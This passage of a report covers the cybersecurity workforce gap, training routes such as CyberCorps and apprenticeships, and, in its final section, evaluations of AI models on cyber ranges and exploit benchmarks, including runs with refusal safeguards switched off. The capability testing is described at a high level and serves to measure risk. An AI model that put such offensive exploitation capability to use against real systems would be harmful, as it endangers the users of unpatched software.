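The next edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), surveyed 16,029 people but did not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2 said this was because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. The share who thought their organisation had the right level of security staff also rose from 30% to 34%.

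Among respondents, 95% reported at least one skills gap in their team, and 59% called their needs critical or significant, up from 44% in 2024. The most common need was AI (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). Application security, the skill closest to fixing flaws in code, came fourth at 28%. Over the previous year, 36% reported budget cuts, 24% layoffs and 39% hiring freezes, all within a point of the 2024 figures.

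Part of the rise from 44% to 59% may reflect a change in who answered, since Americans made up 46% of the 2024 sample and 34% of the 2025 sample. ISC2 also reported the fieldwork dates inconsistently, giving July and August 2025 in the study but May and June in the press release (ISC2, 2025).

In a survey by SANS, a training company, and GIAC, its certification arm, 60% of organisations said that not having the right staff was a bigger problem than not having enough staff, and 40% said the reverse (SANS Institute, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong*, 2026). A year earlier, the two answers were four points apart. The survey had 947 respondents, of whom 72% were security leaders and 16% worked in human resources.

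Respondents had to choose between a shortage of staff and a shortage of skills, which are hard to separate. In the same survey, 60% named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training, and workload and understaffing were together the most common source of stress. Analysts who are busy all week cannot learn to secure cloud systems unless somebody covers for them, so a team may need to raise headcount in the capacity formula before it can raise the share of people with the right skill. The SANS result shows which problem managers notice first, but it doesn't show that teams are large enough.

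In ISC2's 2025 study, 30% of respondents blamed skills shortages on being unable to find the right people, and 29% blamed budgets too small to hire enough staff. A training programme helps the first group of employers much more than the second.

### Job adverts

Job adverts show what employers do, or at least what they announce. CyberSeek tracks the American market and is a joint project of the certification company CompTIA, the labour-market data firm Lightcast and NICE, a US government programme for security education. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reported 514,359 adverts between May 2024 and April 2025, 12% more than in the previous twelve months. The count includes related technical jobs that require substantial security skills.

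CyberSeek also publishes a supply-demand ratio, which stood at 74% in that release. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* explains that a ratio of 83%, the value in an earlier edition, means the country has enough security workers to fill 83% of the jobs employers demand. The fall to 74% suggests a growing shortage, but the ratio counts an advert for a post somebody has just left as demand, even if that person now does the same work elsewhere.

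More recent data, however, show a decline in job adverts. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the American staffing firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 US adverts in the first nine months of 2026, after removing duplicates. That was 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest of the four years on record. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that the comparison with 2025 exaggerates the fall because 2025 was unusually strong. The drop from 2024 is about 4%.

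The mix of jobs changed more than the total did. Multiplying CyberSN's totals by the share of each kind of work gives these approximate numbers:

| Kind of work | Adverts, January–September 2023 | Adverts, January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (running and monitoring security controls) | 128,800 | 97,900 | −24% |
| Product security | 39,100 | 30,200 | −23% |
| Response | 11,200 | 8,500 | −24% |
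| Governance, risk and compliance | 25,700 | 34,900 | +36% |
| All security jobs | 273,500 | 235,800 | −14% |

Employers advertised about a quarter fewer jobs in defending against intruders and a third more in compliance with audits and regulations. Zorz attributed much of the compliance increase to jobs for lawyers who specialise in privacy and security. The SANS Institute survey is consistent with this shift, as 95% of organisations said regulation was affecting their hiring, up from 40% the year before. That rise is so large that a change in the question or the sample may explain part of it.

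CyberSN counted fewer security job adverts than a year earlier in eight of the nine months, even though reports of software flaws multiplied in the spring of 2026. The exception was September, when it counted fewer than 400 more than in September 2025. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Zorz that demand for security leaders had not necessarily disappeared, and that turnover among senior executives was probably delaying decisions to hire. That is plausible for chief security officers but less so for product security, where there were already fewer adverts than in 2023. Advert counts alone don't show whether employers need fewer people or cannot pay for them.

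Trackers' figures also differ, sometimes widely. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) covered a report on the G7 countries by an industry group, the AI Workforce Consortium, which found that senior-titled security roles had grown by 65% in a year and that 28.5% of security adverts asked for AI skills. CyberSN found AI terms in 14.6% of American adverts over the first nine months of 2026. Because the countries and definitions differ, the trend in one tracker over several years is a better guide than a comparison between two.

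### Official counts

Governments count fewer security workers because they define the work more narrowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' page *Information Security Analysts* lists 192,900 such jobs in 2025. These analysts monitor networks, run protective software such as firewalls, check for vulnerabilities and investigate break-ins. The figure excludes people who write patches, whom the bureau classes as software developers, and many of those who install them, whom it classes as network and systems administrators.

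The bureau expects the occupation to grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, to 233,400 jobs, compared with 3% for all employment. Its growth forecasts have fallen from 33% for 2023 to 2033, according to the careers site My Future, and 29% for 2024 to 2034, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*. The latter projection put the number of US analysts at 234,900 in 2034, slightly more than the bureau now expects for 2035.

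The bureau also projects about 14,100 openings a year, while CyberSeek counts about half a million adverts, roughly 36 times as many. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The bureau counts new jobs plus the replacement of people who leave the occupation, so an analyst who moves from one bank to another creates no opening. CyberSeek counts every advert and covers a much wider set of jobs. Treating its count as the number of missing people therefore overestimates the shortage many times over.

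The British government estimates a far smaller gap than ISC2 does, relative to the workforce. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that the country needed about 11,600 new security staff a year and that 8,100 had entered the field in 2023, leaving a gap of about 3,500. The next edition, *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), put the gap at 3,800, or 2.7% of a workforce of about 143,000.

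The British figure covers one year's shortfall, whereas ISC2 tried to measure the total shortage. DSIT argued that unmet need accumulates from year to year. The UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) gives successive annual gaps of 14,100, 11,100, 3,500 and 3,800. These add up to 32,500, or 23% of the workforce, but that would be the accumulated shortage only if no employer had given up on a post, bought the service from outside or found some other way to manage. Even this high estimate is well below the 87% that ISC2's figures seem to imply.

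The narrowing looks real, because a separate survey found something similar. ISC2's *AI skills critical to success of UK cybersecurity workforce* (2026) reported that the share of British organisations with significant staff shortages fell from 23% to 16% between 2024 and 2025. The British government attributed the smaller gap to more graduates and weaker demand. Adverts for security-focused jobs fell by 33% in 2024. If a gap closes because employers have stopped recruiting, no additional flaws get patched.

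### Does the gap measure a shortage?

Economists usually say a job market has a shortage when employers cannot fill posts at the going wage. Pay should then rise faster than elsewhere as employers compete for staff, and funded posts should stay empty. ISC2's number measures neither of these, and ISC2 never claimed that it did. The 2024 study says that the gap is not an estimate of job openings, and that a hiring freeze leaves it unchanged because the organisation still needs the staff.

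Pay is the clearest check on whether security workers are scarce. The median American security analyst earned $124,910 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers, according to Vault's *Industry Outlook*, a careers guide that quotes the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 2025 medians at $129,180 and $50,980. Analysts' pay rose by 3.4% and all workers' by 3.0%, so analysts still earn about two and a half times as much as the typical worker. In ISC2's 2025 study, a fifth of respondents had received no raise in the past year, which is surprising if employers cannot replace them.

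Pay can hide a shortage in two ways. High pay may already reflect years of scarcity, and average pay covers many different jobs. In the SANS survey, 55% of senior hires took six months or longer, and employers named posts needing fifteen or more years' experience as the hardest to fill. A country could have enough security analysts but too few people who can repair a cryptography library.

A better defence of ISC2's approach is that a shortage in the economist's sense is the wrong thing to measure. A hospital that cannot afford a security analyst does not advertise for one or push up wages, but intruders can still get in. An organisation's needs therefore matter more than its budget when judging whether defenders are keeping pace. We should also expect organisations to employ too few defenders, because customers and patients bear much of the harm from a break-in.

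This defence supports the idea of a gap but not the figure of 4.8 million. ISC2 asked security staff how many colleagues their organisations needed, and they did not have to weigh an extra analyst against other hires, such as a nurse. They also had an interest in the answer, since more colleagues would have meant less work for them. If the main obstacle is money, as ISC2's respondents said in 2024, training millions more people would mostly produce more applicants for the same posts.

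Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations with a commercial interest in the results. ISC2, SANS and CompTIA sell certification, training or both, and CyberSN earns its money from recruitment. The SANS survey found that 64% of organisations use certifications to check skills, and that academic degrees rank last among hiring priorities, at 17%. Both findings favour a company that sells certifications. ISC2 deserves some credit for dropping its most quotable number, but its new message, that existing staff need more skills, suits a seller of qualifications at least as well.

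People who choose to answer ISC2's long survey about security careers may differ from those who ignore it, and a large sample does not correct for that. The British government instead pays the polling company Ipsos to telephone organisations and weights the answers to match the population. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Ipsos interviewed 982 businesses for the 2026 edition, published on 29 September, and that 57% were not confident of carrying out at least one of nine basic tasks, up from 49% a year earlier. The margin of error on a sample of that size is about three points at best, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise. This is good evidence that skills are missing, and it comes from a source that, unlike ISC2, does not sell certificates. But it concerns tasks such as setting up a firewall or removing malware, so it does not support the claim that specialists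 lack AI skills.

### Where the staff work

Most of the businesses in that 57% are small. Among large British businesses the figure was 24%, according to Heaton. Only 11% of businesses were unsure how to set up automatic updates, the task that matters most for patching, but 38% were unsure how to detect and remove malware, which a business needs to do once an intruder is inside.

In the 2025 edition, only 14% of public bodies lacked a basic skill, compared with 49% of businesses and 59% of charities. Public bodies were also the most likely to outsource some of their security, at 58%, compared with 31% of businesses and 24% of charities. Four in ten of the charities that outsourced were not confident they could judge whether the supplier was good value.

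Outsourcing makes it harder to tell how well protected a small organisation is. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counted 2,603 British firms that sell security products and services, with 69,600 full-time-equivalent staff. If most of those staff do security work, they could make up close to half of the national security workforce. A provider that manages updates for two hundred shops can protect all of them, even if none of the shops has a security employee to report in a survey.

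Layoffs have been more common at large employers. In ISC2's 2025 study, 32% of respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 staff reported layoffs in security, against 17% at those with fewer than 100. Small firms are unlikely to hire many of the people who lost their jobs, because few companies with twenty employees can justify paying an analyst $129,000 a year. The top five industries, led by computer services and finance, employ 63% of American analysts. Virginia and Maryland, home to many federal agencies and their contractors, had about one in six of the job adverts in the CyberSeek count.

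Comparisons between countries are less reliable. ISC2 derived most of its national estimates from its estimate for the United States, and its 2025 sample had as many respondents from Singapore as from Germany or India (3% each). Nigeria and South Africa each made up 1%. The 7.4% growth in the Middle East and Africa in 2024 may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the decline in North America.

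### Maintainers outside the count

Open-source maintainers hardly appear in any of these sources. ISC2's 2025 study has no category for them. Its respondents were mostly security staff working for their own organisation (62%), consultants (19%) or outside providers (12%), and software developers of every kind made up 2%. Volunteer maintainers could take part only if they also had a day job in security. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs, so it misses unpaid maintainers and probably counts the paid ones among about 1.5 million other developers. Trackers of job adverts also miss maintainers, because projects run by volunteers rarely advertise.

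Yet it was maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports in 2026. Adding two people to curl's security team would increase its headcount by 29%, but none of these counts would reflect the change.

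## How long it takes to train more defenders

In about a year, a newcomer can learn to sort security alerts. Learning to judge whether a flaw in curl is dangerous, or to lead the response to a break-in, usually takes much longer. Most programmes that add defenders produce beginners, but the backlogs of 2026 built up in work that needs experience.

### Routes into the work

The UK government estimates that 11,700 people entered security work in 2024 and 5,500 left it, which raised the British workforce by about 4.5%, to 143,000. The entrants came by these routes:

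| Route | Entrants, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 6,000 | 51% |
| Moves from related jobs | 2,600 | 22% |
| Certificates and private training | 2,500 | 21% |
| Apprenticeships | 600 | 5% |

These figures are imprecise because not all of the 6,000 graduates found security jobs. Of those who graduated in 2021/22, only about 1,780 held a job in the official category of cyber security professional some 15 months later. Others do security work as programmers or consultants, so the number who entered the field is probably between those two figures.

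The researchers inferred the figure of 2,600 people moving from related jobs rather than counting them. A national labour survey showed 11,700 more security professionals than a year earlier, and the researchers attributed to job moves the part of that increase that the other routes did not explain. But the increase is net of people who left, so if the survey is right, more than 11,700 people must have joined.

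A bachelor's degree takes three years in England and four in the United States, and a master's adds one or two. CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which pays for American students' security degrees in exchange for government work, keeps unusually good records. The *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) from NSF, the US science funding agency, counts 6,146 students enrolled since 2001 and 5,341 graduates. At most 13% dropped out, since the other 805 include everyone still studying. About 81% of those who found work since 2015 did so within six months of graduating. Of 440 graduates who had finished their required service at least a year earlier, 48% had spent less than three years in their first post. NSF counts a promotion to a different job with the same employer as leaving the post, so fewer than 48% left the government in that time.

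Entry-level certificates take weeks or months to earn. They show that someone has learned the material, but employers still want experience. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, requires five years of paid security work.

Apprentices earn a wage while they learn. In July 2026 the Pentagon opened a 12-month apprenticeship that, according to MeriTalk, can lead to civilian jobs as a cyber defence analyst or incident responder. Its targets are 90% for completion and 80% for certification, but no apprentice can finish before mid-2027, so nobody knows yet whether the programme will meet them.

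The military also trains people on the job, and recruits owe several years of service in return. After that, the military has to compete with private employers to keep them, so retention depends heavily on pay.

Retraining IT staff or software engineers is probably the quickest way to gain useful defenders, because experienced administrators and programmers already know much of the job. The British government found that 28% of recruits to security firms came from other kinds of work, nearly twice the share who were starting their careers (15%). Most of the rest already worked in security. In ISC2's 2025 study, 22% of respondents said their organisations were training staff from outside the security team to make up for missing skills. Security headcounts don't include the work these people leave behind. When an administrator becomes a security analyst, for example, somebody else has to install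 the patches.

Evidence on retention is poor for every training route except CyberCorps. *Cyber Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that even federal agencies needed better data on the size and cost of their own cyber workforce.

### Beginners and experts

A first-line analyst reviews alerts from monitoring software. If an employee's account logs in from London and Lagos within an hour, the analyst checks whether the employee was travelling or using software that disguises their location, then closes the alert or passes it on. Written instructions cover most cases, so a year of training can be enough.

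Assessing a memory-safety flaw, a mistake in how a program handles the computer's memory, takes a different kind of knowledge. To judge how serious Zeisberg's curl flaw is, someone has to read the code, work out whether an attacker can control the contents of the memory that libcurl mistakenly reuses, and know whether the operating system would block the attack. People learn this by writing and breaking such code for years. In open-source projects they must also earn the existing maintainers' trust, which a certificate can't replace and which usually requires contributing good patches for a long time.

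The person leading the response to an incident may have to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's network before anyone knows where the intruder is, using logs that the intruder may have altered. Few people can practise such decisions outside real incidents.

Employers also have more trouble hiring experienced defenders than beginners. In the SANS Institute survey, 27% of respondents named expert posts as the hardest to fill, while 4% named entry-level posts. In Britain, employers sought two to six years' experience in 63% of adverts for security-focused jobs in 2024.

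Beginners also take up experts' time. The imaginary seven-person team described earlier spends 70 hours a week on reports, clearing seven and receiving nine. Suppose it recruits two people, and for six months each of them takes up five hours a week of the others' time. The team now clears six reports a week, so after 26 weeks its backlog is 78 reports, compared with 52 if it had hired nobody. Once the recruits can work alone, the nine members clear nine reports a week, and the backlog stays at 78.

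### An illustrative stock and flow

A workforce behaves like a bath with the plug out: it stays level only if enough comes in to replace what drains away. With invented but plausible rates, the sum is:

workforce next year = workforce this year × (1 − share leaving) + entrants

ISC2 estimated that the world had 5.5 million cybersecurity workers in 2024 and needed 4.8 million more. If 5% leave each year, 275,000 people must enter every year just to keep the number steady. Reaching 10.3 million workers in five years would take about 1.34 million entrants a year, or 6.7 million in all, of whom 1.9 million would only replace leavers.

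| Share leaving each year | Entrants a year to stand still | Entrants a year to reach 10.3 million in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 165,000 | 1.18 million |
| 5% | 275,000 | 1.34 million |
| 10% | 550,000 | 1.72 million |

Britain's 11,700 entrants equalled 8.6% of its existing workforce. The same rate worldwide would bring in about 470,000 people a year. If 5% of workers left each year, the workforce would reach 6.4 million after five years, closing less than a fifth of the gap to the target.

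A workforce that grew so fast would also be short of experience. After five years of 1.34 million entrants a year, about 59% of security workers would have been in the field for less than five years, compared with about 23% in the steady workforce of 5.5 million. Each experienced worker would, on average, have to supervise more than one beginner while also doing the work that beginners cannot do.

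### Doubling times

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. The security workforce grows far more slowly on almost any estimate:

| Quantity | Growth | Time to double |
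|---|---|---|
| World security workforce, 2023 (ISC2) | 8.7% a year | 8.3 years |
| British security workforce, 2024 | 4.5% a year | 16 years |
| US security analysts, official projection to 2035 | 1.9% a year | 36 years |
| World security workforce, 2024 (ISC2) | 0.1% a year | about 700 years |
| AI time horizon (METR) | – | 3.6 months |

Some counts show faster growth. The number of people officially classed as cyber security professionals in Britain rose by 20% in a year, and ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’* reported figures showing that British security jobs had tripled since 2021. Some of that growth may come from employers changing job titles. Even if all of it is real, the number of jobs takes roughly three years to double.

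Doubling the workforce doubles the work done, provided the newcomers are as good as the rest. Doubling an AI time horizon means that AI can attempt longer tasks, not that twice as much work gets done. A model that succeeds half the time also needs someone to check its results. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, while much of a defender's job is persuading colleagues to act, for example to restart a server. It would therefore make no sense to say that AI is growing 28 times faster than the workforce.

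The comparison is still useful for planning. If METR's trend holds, the tasks that AI can complete will be about ten times longer at the end of a 12-month apprenticeship than at the start. The trend implies ten doublings over a three-year degree, a factor of about a thousand, but that is too far ahead to forecast with confidence. Even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold over the degree.

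Course designers face this problem now. In September 2024, an NSF-funded project at Towson University finished defining what students of AI and security should learn. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Most students who enrolled in a three-year degree in autumn 2024 have not yet graduated.

New training places cannot help in time when reports of flaws multiply within a few months, as they did in the spring of 2026. The remaining options are longer hours, transfers of people who already have the skills, and AI tools.

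### Who will hire beginners

The SANS Institute warned in 2026 that AI was automating the entry-level work that earlier generations learned from. Among surveyed organisations whose roles had changed, 32% had cut security analysts, 26% threat intelligence analysts and 22% incident responders. SANS describes all three as entry-level jobs, although the last two often go to people with some experience. Only 16% of organisations reported a fall in headcount, while 49% reported less manual analysis.

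Hiring data confirm that beginners are having a hard time. In Britain, the share of adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Because there were also a third fewer adverts overall in 2024, the number open to beginners roughly halved from 2023. The growth in senior-titled roles that the AI Workforce Consortium found is consistent with this decline.

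The data do not show that AI is the cause. The fall in Britain began in 2023, when chatbots were new and could do little of an analyst's job on their own. Budget cuts and hiring freezes explain much of it, since a manager who is allowed to fill only one post will usually choose someone who can work alone. AI may well have become a larger cause since then. The SANS survey is weaker evidence than a count of jobs because it asked managers about changes they attributed to AI.

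Entry-level cybersecurity training has no shortage of applicants. The Pentagon received more than 70,000 inquiries about its cyber apprenticeship (Department of War, 2026). The job pays $22,584 a year, according to DefenseScoop, about a sixth of the median American analyst's pay. The Pentagon closed applications early, after receiving over 15,000 (Graham, 2026). The Cyber Reskilling Academy, an earlier program to retrain federal employees, drew 1,500 applicants for 25 places, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Applying takes little effort, and many applicants may lack the aptitude. But if even one in ten of the Pentagon's 15,000 could do the job, that would be 1,500 people, two and a half times the number who enter British security work through apprenticeships in a year.

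Some employers argue that AI could help people learn faster. In a case study for the SANS survey, Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft Federal saw the real risk as using AI to automate the tasks through which people grow, instead of using it to speed up that growth. The same tool could do either. An analyst who closes forty false alarms a day slowly learns what a normal network looks like. If AI closes those alarms, the analyst sees only the difficult cases and may learn faster from them, as long as somebody explains them. Without that help, the analyst may just approve whatever the AI suggests.

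In ISC2's 2025 study, a quarter of respondents said skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to train staff, and another quarter said their organisations had put underqualified people into roles. Companies could use the hours that AI tools save for training, but those that bought the tools to save money have little reason to do so.

The Pentagon's new hiring tests could provide better evidence on whether AI shortens learning. Candidates will do the tasks of a specific job on a simulated network, under a time limit and with help from AI (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). If people with one year's experience did as well as people with ten, that would support the claim that it does, at least for tasks that fit into a timed test.

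### CyberCorps

CyberCorps scholarships cover up to three years of tuition and living costs, and graduates owe the government an equal period of work. The programme now produces about 450 graduates a year, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Its budget was $72 million in fiscal 2025, or about $160,000 per graduate. NSF reports that 72% of supervisors rated these graduates above colleagues in similar posts.

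The number of graduates is small compared with the need. Mark Gorak, who oversees the Pentagon's cyber workforce planning, told a conference in November 2026 that the department was short of 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000. If every CyberCorps graduate joined the department and nobody left, filling those posts would take 53 years.

Funding for the programme became uncertain in 2025. The Trump administration requested $21.7 million for fiscal 2026, a cut of about 65%, but Congress provided $63 million. The administration requested $21.7 million again for 2027, and a congressional report recommended $60 million to $70 million. These figures come from CyberScoop's *CyberCorps is adapting to AI. The budget isn’t keeping up* (2026), an opinion piece by two FDD staff who support the programme. At the 2025 cost per graduate, the requested budget would pay for about 135 graduates a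 year.

The programme has had more trouble placing graduates in jobs than teaching them. Scholarships become loans if graduates do not start a qualifying job within 18 months, and in 2025 agencies froze hiring and withdrew job offers. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, an organiser said that more than 200 students were working together to find a solution. A student at Indiana University, quoted in Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025), faced a debt of about $150,000 and no longer wanted to work for the government.

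NSF's placement rate of 95.3% reflects little of this because it covers every graduate since 2001. If the government had hired nobody from one year's class of 450, the rate would have dropped by only about eight percentage points.

NSF also paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and lifted the pause in January 2026. Many students who did not start that autumn would have graduated in 2027 or 2028, so agencies will notice the loss only then. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cancelled summer internships planned for about 100 students, according to Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the programme already had a growing backlog of graduates without posts by then.

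More scholarships would do little good while agencies are not hiring. The students who organised in 2025 proposed a better rule, under which the government would offer a scholarship only if a job would be available afterwards.

### Other ways to add people

Britain's 600 or so apprentices a year are too few to change the size of its security workforce soon. The government has launched a wider skills programme, TechFirst, whose stated aim for security is to bring in more women, ethnic minorities and disabled people by 2029. The European Commission set up a Cybersecurity Skills Academy in 2023, but it mostly coordinates courses and funding from others, so it is hard to say how many defenders it has added.

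Visas are faster than any training programme because they bring in people who already have the skill. In Britain, 67% of students on postgraduate security courses in 2022/23 came from outside the UK and the EU, so the rules on staying to work after a degree probably affect the supply of graduates more than new courses would. The United States made hiring from abroad more expensive in September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, initially for twelve months. Migration helps the country that receives the worker but usually hurts the one that paid for the education. It adds to the world's capacity only if the worker gets more done in the new job.

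Many government posts also require a security clearance, which can take months. University staff who run CyberCorps told CSET that the government should address these delays to recruit and keep more graduates. If all 450 graduates started three months earlier, the government would gain about 110 person-years of work annually without training anyone else. CyberCorps internships already help because agencies can process students' clearances before they graduate. The students whose internships CISA cancelled lost that head start.

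Higher public pay moves defenders between employers more than it adds new defenders. Pentagon slides published by AFCEA (2026), a military technology association, describe up to 500 new posts for experts, with pay of up to 1.5 times a cabinet secretary's basic rate. Managers may also offer recruitment and retention bonuses worth 25% of basic pay. Five hundred experts would fill only 2% of the Pentagon's shortage, but they could do work that thousands of beginners could not.

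Keeping experienced people can add more capacity than recruiting. Up to 4% of British security workers leave the field each year. Cutting that to 3% would keep about 1,400 people a year, most of whom would need no further training. That is more than twice the number who enter through apprenticeships.

In October 2026, the US armed forces were due to start a new scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, that would have cut the pay of some cyber troops. Days before the change, the Pentagon let the services keep their old incentive payments for another year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). Unless it extends those payments further, the same troops face the cuts in autumn 2027.

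## Tests of how well AI systems find and exploit flaws

People usually need years to become experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Since 2024, AI models have acquired much of that expertise, at least in controlled tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience.

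### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Organisers hide a piece of text in a deliberately weak program, and contestants who break in submit the text as proof. Humans and AI systems can enter the same competitions, which makes them easy to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came 25th in one of the hardest competitions of 2025, one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

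Puzzles test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its second, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. Both networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside.

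In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed at Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These samples are small, and 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

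AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers had planted a weak route in the earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find its own way through. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

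| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Cost of a median solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 78%. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to resist models for much longer.

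AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may have shortened its runs and lowered their cost.

### Exploits for known flaws

Cyber ranges test whether a model can get through a network, which may require only weak passwords or careless settings. Exploit benchmarks test whether it can attack well-protected software. The model starts with a known flaw, so these benchmarks measure the skill needed to attack users who have not yet installed a patch.

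*ExploitBench* (2026) tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Browser makers protect V8 heavily, and the benchmark leaves those protections on. It grades each attempt on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested routinely crashed V8 but did not routinely get as far as running their own code. Models that developers had kept private did much better.

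A crash is often enough to convince a maintainer that a flaw is real. The models publicly available in May were therefore better at producing evidence for bug reports, which maintainers then had to check, than at attacking Chrome's users.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more software. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system that most servers run. Testers can switch defences on or off to see how much each one hinders a model.

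By September, the publicly released model GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for the model before it, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about technology. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The security vendor MindFort describes the set behind the 100% score as 20 serious V8 flaws rather than 41, so the September scores are not strictly comparable with those from May.

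The drop from 100% on the older flaws to 39% on the newer ones may have happened because the model saw discussions of the older flaws in its training data, or because browser makers keep adding protections that make newer flaws harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the better guide to the race between attackers and people installing patches, because that race is over recent flaws. A model with an independent 39% chance of exploiting each of five newly published flaws would still have about a 92% chance of exploiting at least one.

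### Time horizons

The time horizon, which the previous section compared with the growth of the workforce, turns results on many separate tasks into a single length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

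chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

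AISI uses the same idea for security tasks but requires 80% success instead of 50%, which gives shorter horizons. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under those rules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

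AISI's test was then too easy to measure the limits of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without failures, a curve cannot show the task length at which a model starts to fail. METR had the same problem in May, when it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

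METR therefore built harder tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used them to measure the 27-hour horizon mentioned earlier, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder described, used ten professional security experts to apply METR's method to offensive work. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours. The estimates of growth compare as follows:

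| Estimate | Tasks | Success required | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | Offensive security | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

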